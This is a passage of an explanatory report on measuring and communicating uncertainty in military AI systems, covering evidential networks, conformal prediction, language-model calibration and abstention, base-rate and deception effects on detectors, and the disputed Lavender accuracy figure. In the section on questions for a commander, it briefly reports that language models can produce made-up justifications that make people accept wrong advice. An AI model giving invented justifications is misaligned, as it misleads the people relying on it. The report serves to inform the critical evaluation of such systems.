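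Combining the answers is difficult when they conflict. Suppose one classifier gives 99% to bomber and 1% to fighter, while another gives 99% to airliner and 1% to fighter. A standard method, Dempster's rule, keeps only what the two have in common and scales it up to 100%. The result is "fighter, 100%", even though both classifiers gave fighter only 1%. Yager's rule instead moves the conflicting belief to "could be anything", which is safe but of little use to a pilot. Bhutia and colleagues move it to a smaller group of labels, such as "bomber or airliner". If new evidence about an aircraft's intent differs too much from the old, their system stops combining the two and starts again, because the aircraft may have changed its behaviour.

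The system identified the type correctly in 88% of cases and the intent (hostile, non-hostile or suspicious) in 93%. The team had to generate its own data because no suitable public set existed, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the system would assess real aircraft whose pilots are trying to deceive. Reporting a conflict as a short list is still a good idea, because a pilot who sees "bomber or airliner" knows exactly what to check before anyone fires.

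### Evidential networks

An evidential network estimates the amount of evidence for each label in a single run. *Uncertainty Aware AI ML* (Kaplan, Cerutti and colleagues, 2018) describes the method in work sponsored by the US Army Research Laboratory and the British Ministry of Defence. Engineers replace softmax with a function whose outputs are zero or more, and treat each output as an amount of evidence. The strength, S, is the total evidence plus the number of labels. The belief in a label is its evidence divided by S, and the uncertainty is the number of labels divided by S, so the beliefs and the uncertainty add up to 1.

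The table below shows the arithmetic for two labels, "launcher" and "other". The last column gives the probability when the uncertainty is divided equally between them.

| Evidence for launcher | Evidence for other | Belief in launcher | Belief in other | Uncertainty | Probability of launcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| 9 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

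An ordinary score would be 0.50 in both of the last two rows. In the row with evidence of 9 on each side, the training data included many similar images, split between the two sides, so the uncertainty is mostly aleatoric. In the row with no evidence, the training data included nothing like this image, so the uncertainty is epistemic.

To teach a network this behaviour, engineers penalise it for wrong predictions and add a second penalty for evidence that points to the wrong label. The method takes relatively little computing because it needs only one network and one run per image. *Cross-Resolution SAR Target Detection Using Structural Hierarchy Adaptation and Reliable Adjacency Alignment* (2025) uses it to find targets in radar images, partly because the alternatives need more computing.

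The weakness of this method is that the network itself produces the "evidence". It does not store its training images or count how many resemble the new one, so it may output a high evidence score for an image unlike any in its training data. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin, 2022) examines a version that predicts quantities instead of labels and concludes that it is a heuristic, not an exact measure of uncertainty. The titles of two later papers raise the same doubt: *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) and *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024).

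DAIS, the UK–US research programme that developed the method for military use, is more positive. Its summary, *Uncertainty-Aware Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, reports that evidential networks can detect inputs unlike their training data, and that accuracy rises when people take over the most uncertain cases. But DAIS had tested its initial methods only on simulated and academic data, and it called for military data sets to evaluate them further.

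### Three routes to the hospital

Kaplan and colleagues use an invented peacekeeping operation to show what a commander might do with a separate figure for uncertainty. A force called the GoodGuys is trying to stabilise a city divided between two factions, the Capulets and the Montagues. The commander must choose a route and the strength of the escort for medical supplies going from headquarters to a hospital. Route A crosses Capulet territory and Route C crosses Montague territory. Route B follows the border between them and passes the central market.

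The commander has two sources of information. One is the number of people visiting each faction's civic centre, which tends to be higher than normal when that faction is hostile to the GoodGuys. The other is a camera at the market, connected to an evidential network that classifies activity as normal or violent. A second model combines these observations into an opinion on each route. It learned how the observations relate to road safety from 100 days of intelligence reports, during which the Capulets were usually friendly and the Montagues usually were not.

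For each route, the commander sees the belief that it is safe, the belief that it is dangerous (the disbelief in its safety) and the uncertainty:

| What the commander knows | Route A | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about today | safe 0.78, dangerous 0.20, uncertain 0.02 | safe 0.77, dangerous 0.21, uncertain 0.02 | safe 0.21, dangerous 0.77, uncertain 0.02 |
| Capulet attendance normal, Montague high; market normal | safe 0.92, dangerous 0.06, uncertain 0.02 | safe 0.91, dangerous 0.07, uncertain 0.02 | safe 0.13, dangerous 0.84, uncertain 0.03 |
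| Both attendances normal; market normal | safe 0.90, dangerous 0.08, uncertain 0.02 | safe 0.91, dangerous 0.07, uncertain 0.02 | safe 0.54, dangerous 0.37, uncertain 0.09 |
| Both attendances normal; market violent | safe 0.66, dangerous 0.15, uncertain 0.19 | safe 0.02, dangerous 0.50, uncertain 0.48 | safe 0.54, dangerous 0.37, uncertain 0.09 |
| Both attendances normal; camera network cannot classify the scene | safe 0.88, dangerous 0.09, uncertain 0.03 | safe 0.79, dangerous 0.08, uncertain 0.13 | safe 0.55, dangerous 0.36, uncertain 0.09 |

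With no observations, the model draws on all 100 days. There are two possible outcomes, safe and dangerous, so the uncertainty is 2 ÷ (100 + 2), or about 0.02. On an ordinary day, with the Montagues hostile and the market calm, the uncertainty stays low, and the commander can take Route A or B with a light escort.

If Montague attendance is normal, the faction is probably friendly that day. This rarely happened in the 100 days, so the model has few comparable cases and the uncertainty for Route C rises to 0.09. Routes A and B remain good choices.

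The market usually turns violent only when both factions are hostile, so violence there is much more unusual when attendance at both centres is normal. Almost none of the 100 days combined the two. The uncertainty for Route B jumps to 0.48, and the commander has to choose between A and C. Route A is more likely to be safe, but its uncertainty of 0.19 is more than twice that of Route C. Kaplan and colleagues suggest a heavier escort on either route.

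In the last case, the camera network outputs a belief of 0 for "normal", a belief of 0 for "violent" and an uncertainty of 1. The system alerts the commander that it cannot interpret the video, and the commander has staff watch it. They see people in the market performing a synchronised dance, which was not in the network's training data. Local experts explain that two tribes perform this ancient ritual when preparing to attack a common enemy. The commander sends the supplies with a heavy ground and air escort.

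The numbers for the routes would not have led to that decision. Even with the dance under way, the belief that Route A was safe was 0.88, and for Route B it was 0.79. A commander who looked only at these would have sent a light escort. The uncertainty was useful because somebody looked at the video because of it, and because the system showed which source it came from.

However, the example assumes that the network will assign high uncertainty to unfamiliar activity. A real network might have classified the dance as normal activity with high confidence, and then nobody would have watched the video. The example shows the value of a good measure of uncertainty, but not that evidential networks provide one.

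### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single label with a set of labels, such as "tank or lorry", and controls how often the set leaves out the right one. It works with any recogniser that scores every label.

Suppose engineers have 99 calibration cases with known answers and will accept an error rate of 10%:

1. For each case, they take 1 minus the score that the recogniser gave to the correct label. A high result means that the recogniser did badly.
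2. They sort the 99 results from smallest to largest.
3. They multiply one more than the number of cases by the success rate they want, rounding up if necessary: (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90. The cut-off is therefore the 90th smallest result. Say it is 0.85.
4. For a new image, they keep every label for which 1 minus the score is no more than 0.85, which means every label with a score of at least 0.15.

If the recogniser outputs "tank 0.80, lorry 0.15, bus 0.05", the operator sees "tank or lorry".

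The cut-off works because, if the new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of falling within the first 90 places, however poor the recogniser is, though a poor recogniser produces longer sets. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses the same rule to decide when to raise an alarm during test flights, so that engineers can choose in advance what share of dangers they will accept missing.

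The 90% guarantee applies to the average over all cases. It does not mean that a particular set has a 90% chance of containing the right label, or that the sets will contain it for 90% of each class. If 50 of 1,000 vehicles are launchers, the sets could contain the right label for 900 vehicles and still miss every launcher. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which the sets reach 90% by covering all the familiar cases and consistently miss the unfamiliar ones.

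Engineers can calculate a separate cut-off for launchers if they have enough launchers with known labels. They need at least nine for a 10% error rate and at least 99 for a 1% error rate. With only eight at the 10% rate, the cut-off would be the ninth smallest of eight results, which doesn't exist, so the only safe set is the full list of labels. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns that even with these minimums met, the sets will be very large unless every class has many examples. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) shows how to give a guarantee for each of several groups chosen in advance, such as desert and forest images. No method can give an exact guarantee for every possible input from a limited number of cases.

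*Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) points out that there is also no guarantee after a shift in the data. If the calibration images were taken in summer and the new ones in winter, the 90% figure no longer holds. If the vehicle's type is missing from the list of labels, no set can contain the right answer.

Conformal prediction takes very little computing in the form described here. It does not separate the kinds of uncertainty, because a long set could result from haze or an unfamiliar vehicle. Operators may still find a short list easier to act on than a decimal.

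### Language models: the probability of the words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it used gives the probability of the whole answer. This probability falls as the answer gets longer, so ten tokens at 0.9 each come to only 0.35. Researchers often correct for length by taking a kind of average of the token probabilities, which here is 0.9.

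These probabilities require almost no extra computation because the model already calculates them. Their main defect is that they depend on the choice of words as well as the facts. The model divides probability between "The brigade is moving north" and "The unit is heading north", so each sentence looks less certain than the claim they share. A false statement can also receive a high probability if it uses a stock phrase.

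Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that raw models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but the training that turns them into helpful assistants makes their calibration worse, even where their accuracy improves. They also found no calibration figures in the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. A defence buyer therefore has to ask for these figures or measure them.

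Access can be a problem too, because companies that sell models over the internet often restrict what customers can see. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) requested the five most likely candidates for each token from GPT-5.4 but received only one.

### Confidence stated in words

The easiest method is to ask the model how sure it is. This adds one line to the answer and needs no access to the model's internals. But a reply of "90%" is also generated text, and nothing guarantees that answers given with that figure are right 90% of the time.

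Some models are good at estimating how likely their answers are to be right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked for a probability with each answer. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise calculation, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that no model could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Someone who guessed among the four options and always said 25% would have a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was newer than several of the others.

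How closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy also depends on the difficulty of the task. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 and found an average stated confidence of 88% but an accuracy of 79%. The models were underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones. When guessing a person's age at death to within a year, they stated 34% confidence but were right less than 10% of the time.

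Newer models have the same weakness in reasoning tasks. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), GPT-5.4 had an expected calibration error of 0.48 on logic problems when it stated its confidence before solving them. Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rose from 0.34 before solving the problems to 0.47 afterwards, so working through a problem made its confidence less reliable. Calibration errors were lower on trivia questions. This is a problem for military staff because assessing what an enemy will do next is much more like solving a logic problem than answering a trivia question.

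Averages can also hide large differences in accuracy between models that state similar confidence. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave several models a quiz on reading charts. GPT-5.6-sol stated an average confidence of 97.9% and was right 97.1% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 97.8% and was right 84.3% of the time. In a second test, the models answered questions from a folder of financial documents. Adding irrelevant documents reduced Gemini's accuracy from 85.2% to 67.5%. Sánchez concludes that whoever signs an assessment needs a record linking each claim to its source, because a person can check such a record. Sánchez plans to test defence staff work next.

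Asking a model to state its confidence works poorly with small models, such as those a unit might run offline on its own laptop. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with three to nine billion parameters state close to the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Their token probabilities are a better guide.

### Agreement across repeated answers

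Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. OpenAI did this informally in *Why language models hallucinate*, asking a widely used chatbot for the title of a researcher's dissertation. The chatbot gave three different titles, all wrong.

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) measured how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning. They generated ten answers to each question and used software to group those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer, then calculated the entropy of the groups. If eight of ten answers have a brigade moving north and two have it moving east, the semantic entropy is 0.72 bits, and if all ten agree, it is zero.

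Researchers judge such measures by how often a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect measure scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 on the models of the time, higher than the alternatives that Farquhar and colleagues tested.

Semantic entropy has not held up well on newer models. Pawar and colleagues, who work at the bank BNY, tested it on GPT-5.4 with seven sets of questions and found scores between 0.48 and 0.62, which is little better than chance. The main reason is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Depending on the set, all ten answers had the same meaning for between 39% and 99% of the questions the model got wrong, so their entropy was zero. Farquhar and colleagues had warned that their method would miss consistent errors, such as those learned from faulty training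 data.

A measure based on token probabilities, averaged over the same repeated answers, did better on GPT-5.4, with scores from 0.56 to 0.81. Pawar and colleagues also trained classifiers to combine both signals, and one of these came first in nearly half the comparisons. But no method was best everywhere, and the combined methods need examples with known answers. Most of the question sets also had 200 questions or fewer.

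Generating ten answers also takes about ten times the computing of generating one, plus the work of grouping them. For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into separate claims, write questions that each claim would answer and generate three new answers to every question. With two questions per claim, a briefing of 40 claims would need 240 extra answers. Disagreement among the answers is a clear sign that the answer is unreliable or the question ambiguous. Agreement is much weaker evidence of reliability, and ten identical answers from one model should never count as ten sources.

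### Declining to answer

A language model can also decline to answer, which is the simplest signal for a busy reader, but developers have done little to reward this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that tests based on accuracy reward guessing. If a right answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing scores better on average than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

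The company Artificial Analysis scores models in this second way, subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. In its first results (Artificial Analysis, 2025), the best models scored only slightly above zero. A year later, Claude Fable 5.2 leads *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) with 67, even though the company has since removed the questions that had become too easy. This is rapid progress, but Fable answers 79% of the questions correctly, so a score of 67 means that it answers about 12% wrongly. That is more than half of the 21% that it fails to get right.

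Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate on that last measure, at 4%. This figure should be interpreted cautiously, because a model can achieve a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question that is difficult for it. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, ranks third.

Abstention is useful only if a model declines the right questions. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight recent models 194 multiple-choice questions on Arctic science, each with an option to abstain. They then replaced each correct answer with another wrong one and asked again. With the correct answer available, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained and ChatGPT Astra abstained 63% of the time. Removing the correct answer raised abstention by only five percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for just two models, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. For most of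 the models, then, abstention mainly reflected a general level of caution.

*PhantomBench* (2026) found something similar when it asked smaller models about things that do not exist. Models that often declined those questions also tended to decline questions about real things. The models made something up 33% of the time when asked what an invented concept meant, but were wrong only 16% of the time when asked whether it existed. An analyst who wants a summary of an unfamiliar militia's history should first ask whether the model has any record of that militia.

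Having a model decline questions adds no running costs, but people must then answer them. A model that declines 63% of answerable questions leaves most of that work to staff, who may switch under pressure to a model that always answers.

### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends on the type of system, how much of its internal workings the user can access, and how long the decision can wait. Every method in the table needs testing on cases that resemble the intended use and have known answers.

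| Type of system | Access to its internals | Time available | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser bought from a supplier | Final score only | Seconds | Platt scaling, fitted to the unit's own record of right and wrong detections |
| Recogniser bought from a supplier | Scores for all labels | Seconds | Conformal prediction, with a separate cut-off for any class that must not be missed |
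| Recogniser on a small drone | Full, including training | Fractions of a second | Evidential network, with its scores recalibrated |
| Recogniser at a ground station | Full, including training | Seconds to minutes | Ensemble, with its average score recalibrated and strong disagreement shown to the operator |
| Several classifiers tracking one object | Scores for all labels | Seconds, improving over time | Combination that reports a conflict as a short list of labels |
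| Platform that ranks targets | Usually only the ranking | Minutes to hours | A record of how often items at each rank proved right; separate checks on the recognisers that feed it |
| Language model, short factual question | Text only | Seconds | Permission to decline, plus a stated confidence recalibrated on similar questions |
| Language model, short factual question | Text and token probabilities | A minute or more | Repeated answers combined with token probabilities |
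| Language model, long briefing | Text only | An hour or more | A source for every claim, checked by a person; repeated questions for the claims that matter most |
| Language model, judgement of enemy intent | Any | Any | No reliable number from the model; an analyst's own statement of likelihood and analytic confidence |

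## Checking that the number holds in the field

Engineers fit and test all these methods on cases with known answers. In the field, the mix of vehicles, the landscape, enemy behaviour and the records may all differ from those cases, but the scores on the screen look the same as before.

### When the target is rare

Suppose a detector finds 95% of missile launchers and wrongly flags 2% of other vehicles. Among 10,000 vehicles, the base rate changes its results as follows:

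| Launchers | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 100 | 98% |
| 500 | 475 | 190 | 71% |
| 50 | about 47 | 199 | 19% |

The first row might describe a supplier's test, which needs plenty of launchers to measure the detector's performance, and the last row might describe a real province. A buyer who reads "98% of alarms correct" in the test report will be badly misled about its alarms there, even though the detector performs exactly as it did in the test.

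Staff can correct a score for the new base rate if they can estimate that rate. They convert the score to odds, multiply by the odds of a launcher in the field and divide by the odds in the test. A score of 0.87 is odds of about 6.7 to 1. If engineers calibrated the score on a test set that was half launchers (odds of 1 to 1), and the field has 50 launchers among 10,000 vehicles (1 to 199), the corrected odds are 6.7 ÷ 199, or a probability of about 3%. This works only if launchers and other vehicles look the same in the field as in the test and only their proportions have changed.

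The total number of alarms may reveal the problem even though no single detection does. An analyst who sees 247 alarms where other intelligence suggests 50 launchers should realise that most are false. Estimating the number of launchers from the alarms alone is risky. If the false-alarm rate is 2%, 247 alarms imply about 50 launchers. At 2.5%, which would be hard to tell apart from 2% in a small test, there would be about 250 alarms even with no launchers.

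### New surroundings

Distribution shift changes the detector's error rates themselves. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), illustrates this with overhead images of Houston, Orenburg in Russia and Liers in Germany. A model that learned to find flooded buildings in Houston might not find them in the other two places, where the landscape is very different. The brief gives no error rates for this example.

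The surroundings can also change while the system stays where it is. Models that had successfully predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. A model of an army's movements could fail in the same way if the army starts moving only at night.

Probasco and colleagues note that operators can only sometimes see performance getting worse. Operators can easily spot a box drawn around a boulder, but if the recogniser misses a launcher under snow, nothing appears on the screen to alert them.

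### Deception

In a test, the 2% of ordinary vehicles that cause false alarms look like launchers by chance, but an enemy can make lookalikes on purpose. If the enemy adds 100 decoys to the province with 50 launchers, and the detector flags them as readily as real ones, the decoys cause 95 more false alarms, and only 14% of all alarms are right. If camouflage nets then cut the share of real launchers detected from 95% to 40%, the share of alarms that are right falls to about 6%. The detector's scores may stay the same. Total alarms rise from 247 to about 314, so the system may even seem to be finding more launchers.

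A second sensor helps if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Without decoys or nets, if an alarm counted only when a second detector with the same error rates agreed, about 45 true alarms and 4 false ones would remain, so 92% would be right. Two cameras that the same decoy can fool would not help in this way.

Deception also affects the data developers use to build the model. According to Probasco and colleagues, some adversaries are better than others at avoiding intelligence collection, and some manipulate data. Adversaries also hide their rare and valuable weapons, so developers have few examples of the things commanders most want to find. Where observations are this scarce, Probasco and colleagues consider AI less valuable than traditional intelligence analysis, which can draw on a richer understanding of the case.

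Friendly sources, as well as the enemy, can skew data. A unit with poor communications may misreport its position, and both people and software can rely too much on a sensor that sends far more data than the others.

### Old records

A record that was correct when someone entered it can be wrong by the time someone uses it. If 1% of sites change their use each month, a correct record has about a 62% chance of still being correct after four years (0.99 to the power of 48). The 1% is an invented figure for illustration, and the rate is probably much higher near a front line.

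The only sign is the date, if the display includes it. Even that date can mislead when one database imports an entry from another and gives it a new date. The relevant date is when somebody last checked the site, which was a central problem in the strike on the school in Minab.

### Chains of models

Suppose one model labels a vehicle, a second matches it to a known unit and a third predicts where the unit will go. If each is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 86% of the time. With ten such models, all ten are right 60% of the time.

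Errors are rarely fully independent. If the three models tend to fail on the same cases, perhaps because of haze, the result is better than 86%, though it cannot exceed 95%. It may also be worse than 86%, because developers may have tested the second model on cleaner data than the first one supplies.

When models run in a chain, the user often sees only the last model's score, which covers only the last step. To find the error rate of the whole chain, testers have to run it from the original image to the final output. Keeping the score from each stage helps an analyst see which stages added uncertainty.

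### Software that looks for unfamiliar inputs

Engineers can add a detector that measures how much a new image differs from the training data and raises an alert when the difference exceeds a chosen cut-off. Ensembles and evidential networks can both do this, and the DAIS programme suggests that such alerts would let decision-makers rely on a system only when it is reliable.

A detector that flags unfamiliar images can give more false alerts than true ones when such images are rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 images are unfamiliar, and the detector catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of the familiar ones. It will give 160 true alerts and 490 false ones, and miss 40 unfamiliar images. Operators may start to ignore the alerts if about three in four are false. These rates are invented, and the real ones for military images are largely not publicly known.

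A larger problem is that the detector flags unfamiliar images, not wrong answers. It may react to a new paint scheme that causes no errors, and it cannot react to a change that causes errors but leaves the images looking normal.

| What has changed | Would the detector react? | What else could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers are rarer than in the test | No, because each image looks familiar | An independent estimate of how many launchers there are |
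| New terrain, weather or type of vehicle | Often, if the image changes enough | An expert who checks a sample of images, including some with no alarm |
| Decoys | Not if they are good, because they resemble the launchers in the training data | A different type of sensor |
| Camouflage | Perhaps, if the net looks odd; not if it looks like a bush | Radar, or a comparison with earlier images of the place |
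| An old record | No, because the record is not part of the image | The date of the last real check |
| An error earlier in a chain | Sometimes, if it gives the next model a strange input | The score from each stage |

Such a detector can catch more changes if engineers compare whole batches of images. A single snowy image may fall below the cut-off, but a thousand slightly unusual images in one day are a clear sign of change.

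### What a test can establish

Suppose a system completes 300 trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of such a run would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. Testers can therefore be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, but they cannot rule out a rate only slightly lower. A system with a failure rate of 0.9% that processes 10,000 vehicles a day would make 90 errors a day.

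If no trial fails, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a rough upper limit on the failure rate. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, testers need about 470 trials instead of 300 to support the 1% limit.

The trials also have to be separate. Three hundred frames from one video of one lorry are closer to a single trial than to 300. The result applies only to the conditions tested, so trials in desert, forest and snow don't support any limit for towns. If testers ran 100 trials in each of those three conditions, they can support a limit of 1% for that mix, but only 3% for snow alone.

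Detection rates for rare targets are less certain because there are few examples to test on. A detector that finds 38 of 40 launchers has a measured detection rate of 95%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 83% to 99%. A test report is more useful if it says "found 38 of 40 launchers, in daylight, in desert" than if it says "95% accurate", because a commander planning a night operation in a forest can see that the result does not apply.

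Developers sometimes add simulated data. Probasco and colleagues think this can work for missiles, tanks, aircraft and ships, whose physics engineers understand and can test. It works much less well for human decisions. The brief also cites research showing that developers have adequately validated few tactical or operational models beyond those based on physics. Armed forces still use models that lack adequate validation, because they help people structure decisions and challenge assumptions. This is reasonable, but it does not justify trusting a model's estimate that a plan has a 70% chance of success.

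### When the truth comes late or never

After a system enters service, staff should keep comparing its outputs with what turned out to be true, though in war they often can't. Suppose a unit follows up 100 alarms and confirms that 50 were right and 10 were wrong, but never resolves the other 40. The share that were right is somewhere between 50% and 90%. Leaving out the unresolved alarms gives 83%, which is a fair estimate only if they resemble the resolved ones. They may well differ, because a wreck on an open road is easier to inspect than one under a collapsed building.

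Strikes also distort the record, because commanders mostly attack the targets that look most certain. Checks after a strike therefore reveal little about the doubtful alarms and nothing about the launchers the system missed. A unit can partly correct this by thoroughly investigating a random sample of alarms. Misses are harder to find. In the province with 50 launchers, the detector misses two or three among more than 9,700 vehicles with no alarm, and a random check of 500 of those vehicles would probably find none. Checking the vehicles that scored just below the cut-off is probably a better use of time.

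If it takes six weeks to confirm what was actually there, the error rate shows how well the system handled the camouflage the enemy was using six weeks ago. While they wait for confirmation, staff can track the daily number of alarms, the average score, and how often analysts or other sensors disagree with the system. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to investigate, but it does not show that accuracy has fallen. For example, the number of alarms could drop because the recogniser is missing launchers or because the launchers have left.

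A force can also drive its own vehicles through the area and see whether the system identifies them. This immediately shows how the system performs in the current weather and terrain, but it doesn't test the system against the enemy's decoys.

All these checks take time that staff may not have. If nobody can check a system's outputs, its last test result becomes less reliable each month. The people who use the system should then know how old that result is.

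### Questions for a commander

Probasco and colleagues offer commanders a framework organised around scope, data, and human-machine interaction. An earlier version appeared at a conference as *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024).

A commander should ask what the system is for and what it is not for. A tool that finds a sniper's blind spots in an image has a narrow task, so people can test it thoroughly. Some companies have instead demonstrated a "battle buddy" based on a language model, which identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence, drafts plans and sends commands to a drone. Without clear limits, operators are likely to use it for things nobody has tested. A commander should also ask who the system is for, because a tool that summarises reports for a trained intelligence officer may be unsuitable for a senior commander who lacks the background to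 spot its errors.

Predictions deserve extra scrutiny unless they rest on well-understood physics and directly relevant data, as predictions of a ballistic missile's impact point do. Weather forecasters have vast amounts of data and understand the physics, but their forecasts are reliable only about a week ahead. An enemy's actions are much harder to predict, and some of that uncertainty will remain however good the system is.

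The data heading covers whether the training data support the system's conclusions, how the data were collected, how often they are updated and what irregularities they contain. A system that predicts uprisings from social media does badly under this heading because it may have millions of posts but at most a few hundred uprisings to learn from, and what people post may not match what they think or do.

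Under the last heading, commanders should judge the operator and the software as one system. Language models can produce made-up justifications for their recommendations, and experiments have shown that such explanations make people more willing to accept wrong advice. Organisations may also cut staff too far because the software seems easy to use. *Beyond Targeting*, a later CSET brief (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), reports that the XVIII Airborne Corps's team of 20 did work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. That leaves far fewer people to notice when an output looks wrong.

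CSET recommends five measures:

- Set the time, place and conditions in which a unit may use the system.
- Train operators, and make those involved in lethal operations pass an examination.
- Recertify units regularly, and share performance figures with data scientists and testers.
- Appoint an officer in each unit who is responsible for the proper use of AI.
- Record the system's flaws and the users' mistakes.

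The first matters most for a score that may stop being reliable. Probasco and colleagues say that commanders should be able to reverse a deployment, and should adjust or end it when conditions change in ways that affect the AI. They point to the US Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a gun that can fire by itself but that crews set to do so only under strict conditions.

The framework is a good list of questions, but it contains few numbers. It does not specify how different a new setting has to be before the old test results no longer apply, or how many errors should end a deployment. Commanders need to set these limits before an operation, because withdrawing a system partway through is much harder if nobody has agreed on what would justify it.

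### Lavender and the 90%

The best-known accuracy figure for a military AI system is for Lavender, which the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad (Abraham, 2024, *‘Lavender’*). Abraham's report, which the AI Incident Database has reprinted, relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and that at its peak it marked about 37,000 people.

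About two weeks into the war, according to these officers, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found that it was right in 90% of cases. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target to make sure it was a man.

The sample contained only people whom Lavender had flagged, so the 90% is the share of its flags that were right. It does not measure how many militants Lavender missed. It also differs from 90% accuracy across the whole population, which would mean misclassifying 230,000 of Gaza's 2.3 million people.

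The figure also depends on the threshold. One officer said that on days without enough targets, they attacked people with lower ratings. If 90% of the first 10,000 people marked were militants, but only 60% of the next 10,000, the share for the whole list would be 75%, and a test on the first group would not show the drop.

The definition of a correct result is a more serious problem. The staff reportedly checked for "affiliation with Hamas", yet a senior officer described the remaining 10% as people outside its military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza, so a police officer might be affiliated with it without being a fighter. Another source said that the training data included civil defence workers and that this made Lavender more likely to select civilians. If the checkers used an equally loose definition, they would have counted such people as correct results.

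A manual check also measures how often the software agrees with the checkers, who may have relied on the same mistaken data. Sources said that Lavender sometimes flagged people using a phone that had once belonged to a Hamas operative. Phones changed hands constantly during the war, so a correct match could soon be wrong. Confirming that the target was a man would not catch this error if the phone had passed to a brother or a son.

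Lavender's ratings may not be probabilities. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) describe its method as "positive-unlabeled learning". Developers give the software data on a few confirmed militants and many people whose status is unknown, and it rates everyone by their similarity to the confirmed militants. Without confirmed civilians for comparison, nobody can tell from such data alone whether 80% of the people rated 80 are militants.

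A post from the Lieber Institute at West Point applied the 10% error rate to the 37,000 people marked and concluded that Lavender may have misidentified thousands of civilians. Ten percent of 37,000 is 3,700. If the sample was 300 people, chance alone would widen this to between about 2,600 and 5,200, and a different threshold or definition could move it well outside that range. The figure also estimates how many people were wrongly marked, not how many were wrongly attacked.

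The Israeli military rejects this account. In *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. Its directives require analysts to verify each target independently.

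The IDF repeated this in 2026, after Abraham and Rachel Szor released the film *NAZA*. In a statement on 11 September, it said that only people select and approve strikes. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports a longer reply, in which the military said that the intelligence staff in the film usually described only the first stages of a longer process. The military also said that it assesses the results of its strikes and that these assessments have led to reviews of hundreds of incidents.

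Outsiders cannot settle the dispute. Fortune (2024) could not verify the officers' accounts, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that nobody can fully judge the claims without access to the systems. The two sides are also partly describing different things, since directives set out what analysts must do and the officers describe what they did. Footage that Abraham obtained of a 2023 lecture counts against the 2024 denial. In it, the head of an Israeli military AI centre described software that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, but also said that people make the final decisions.

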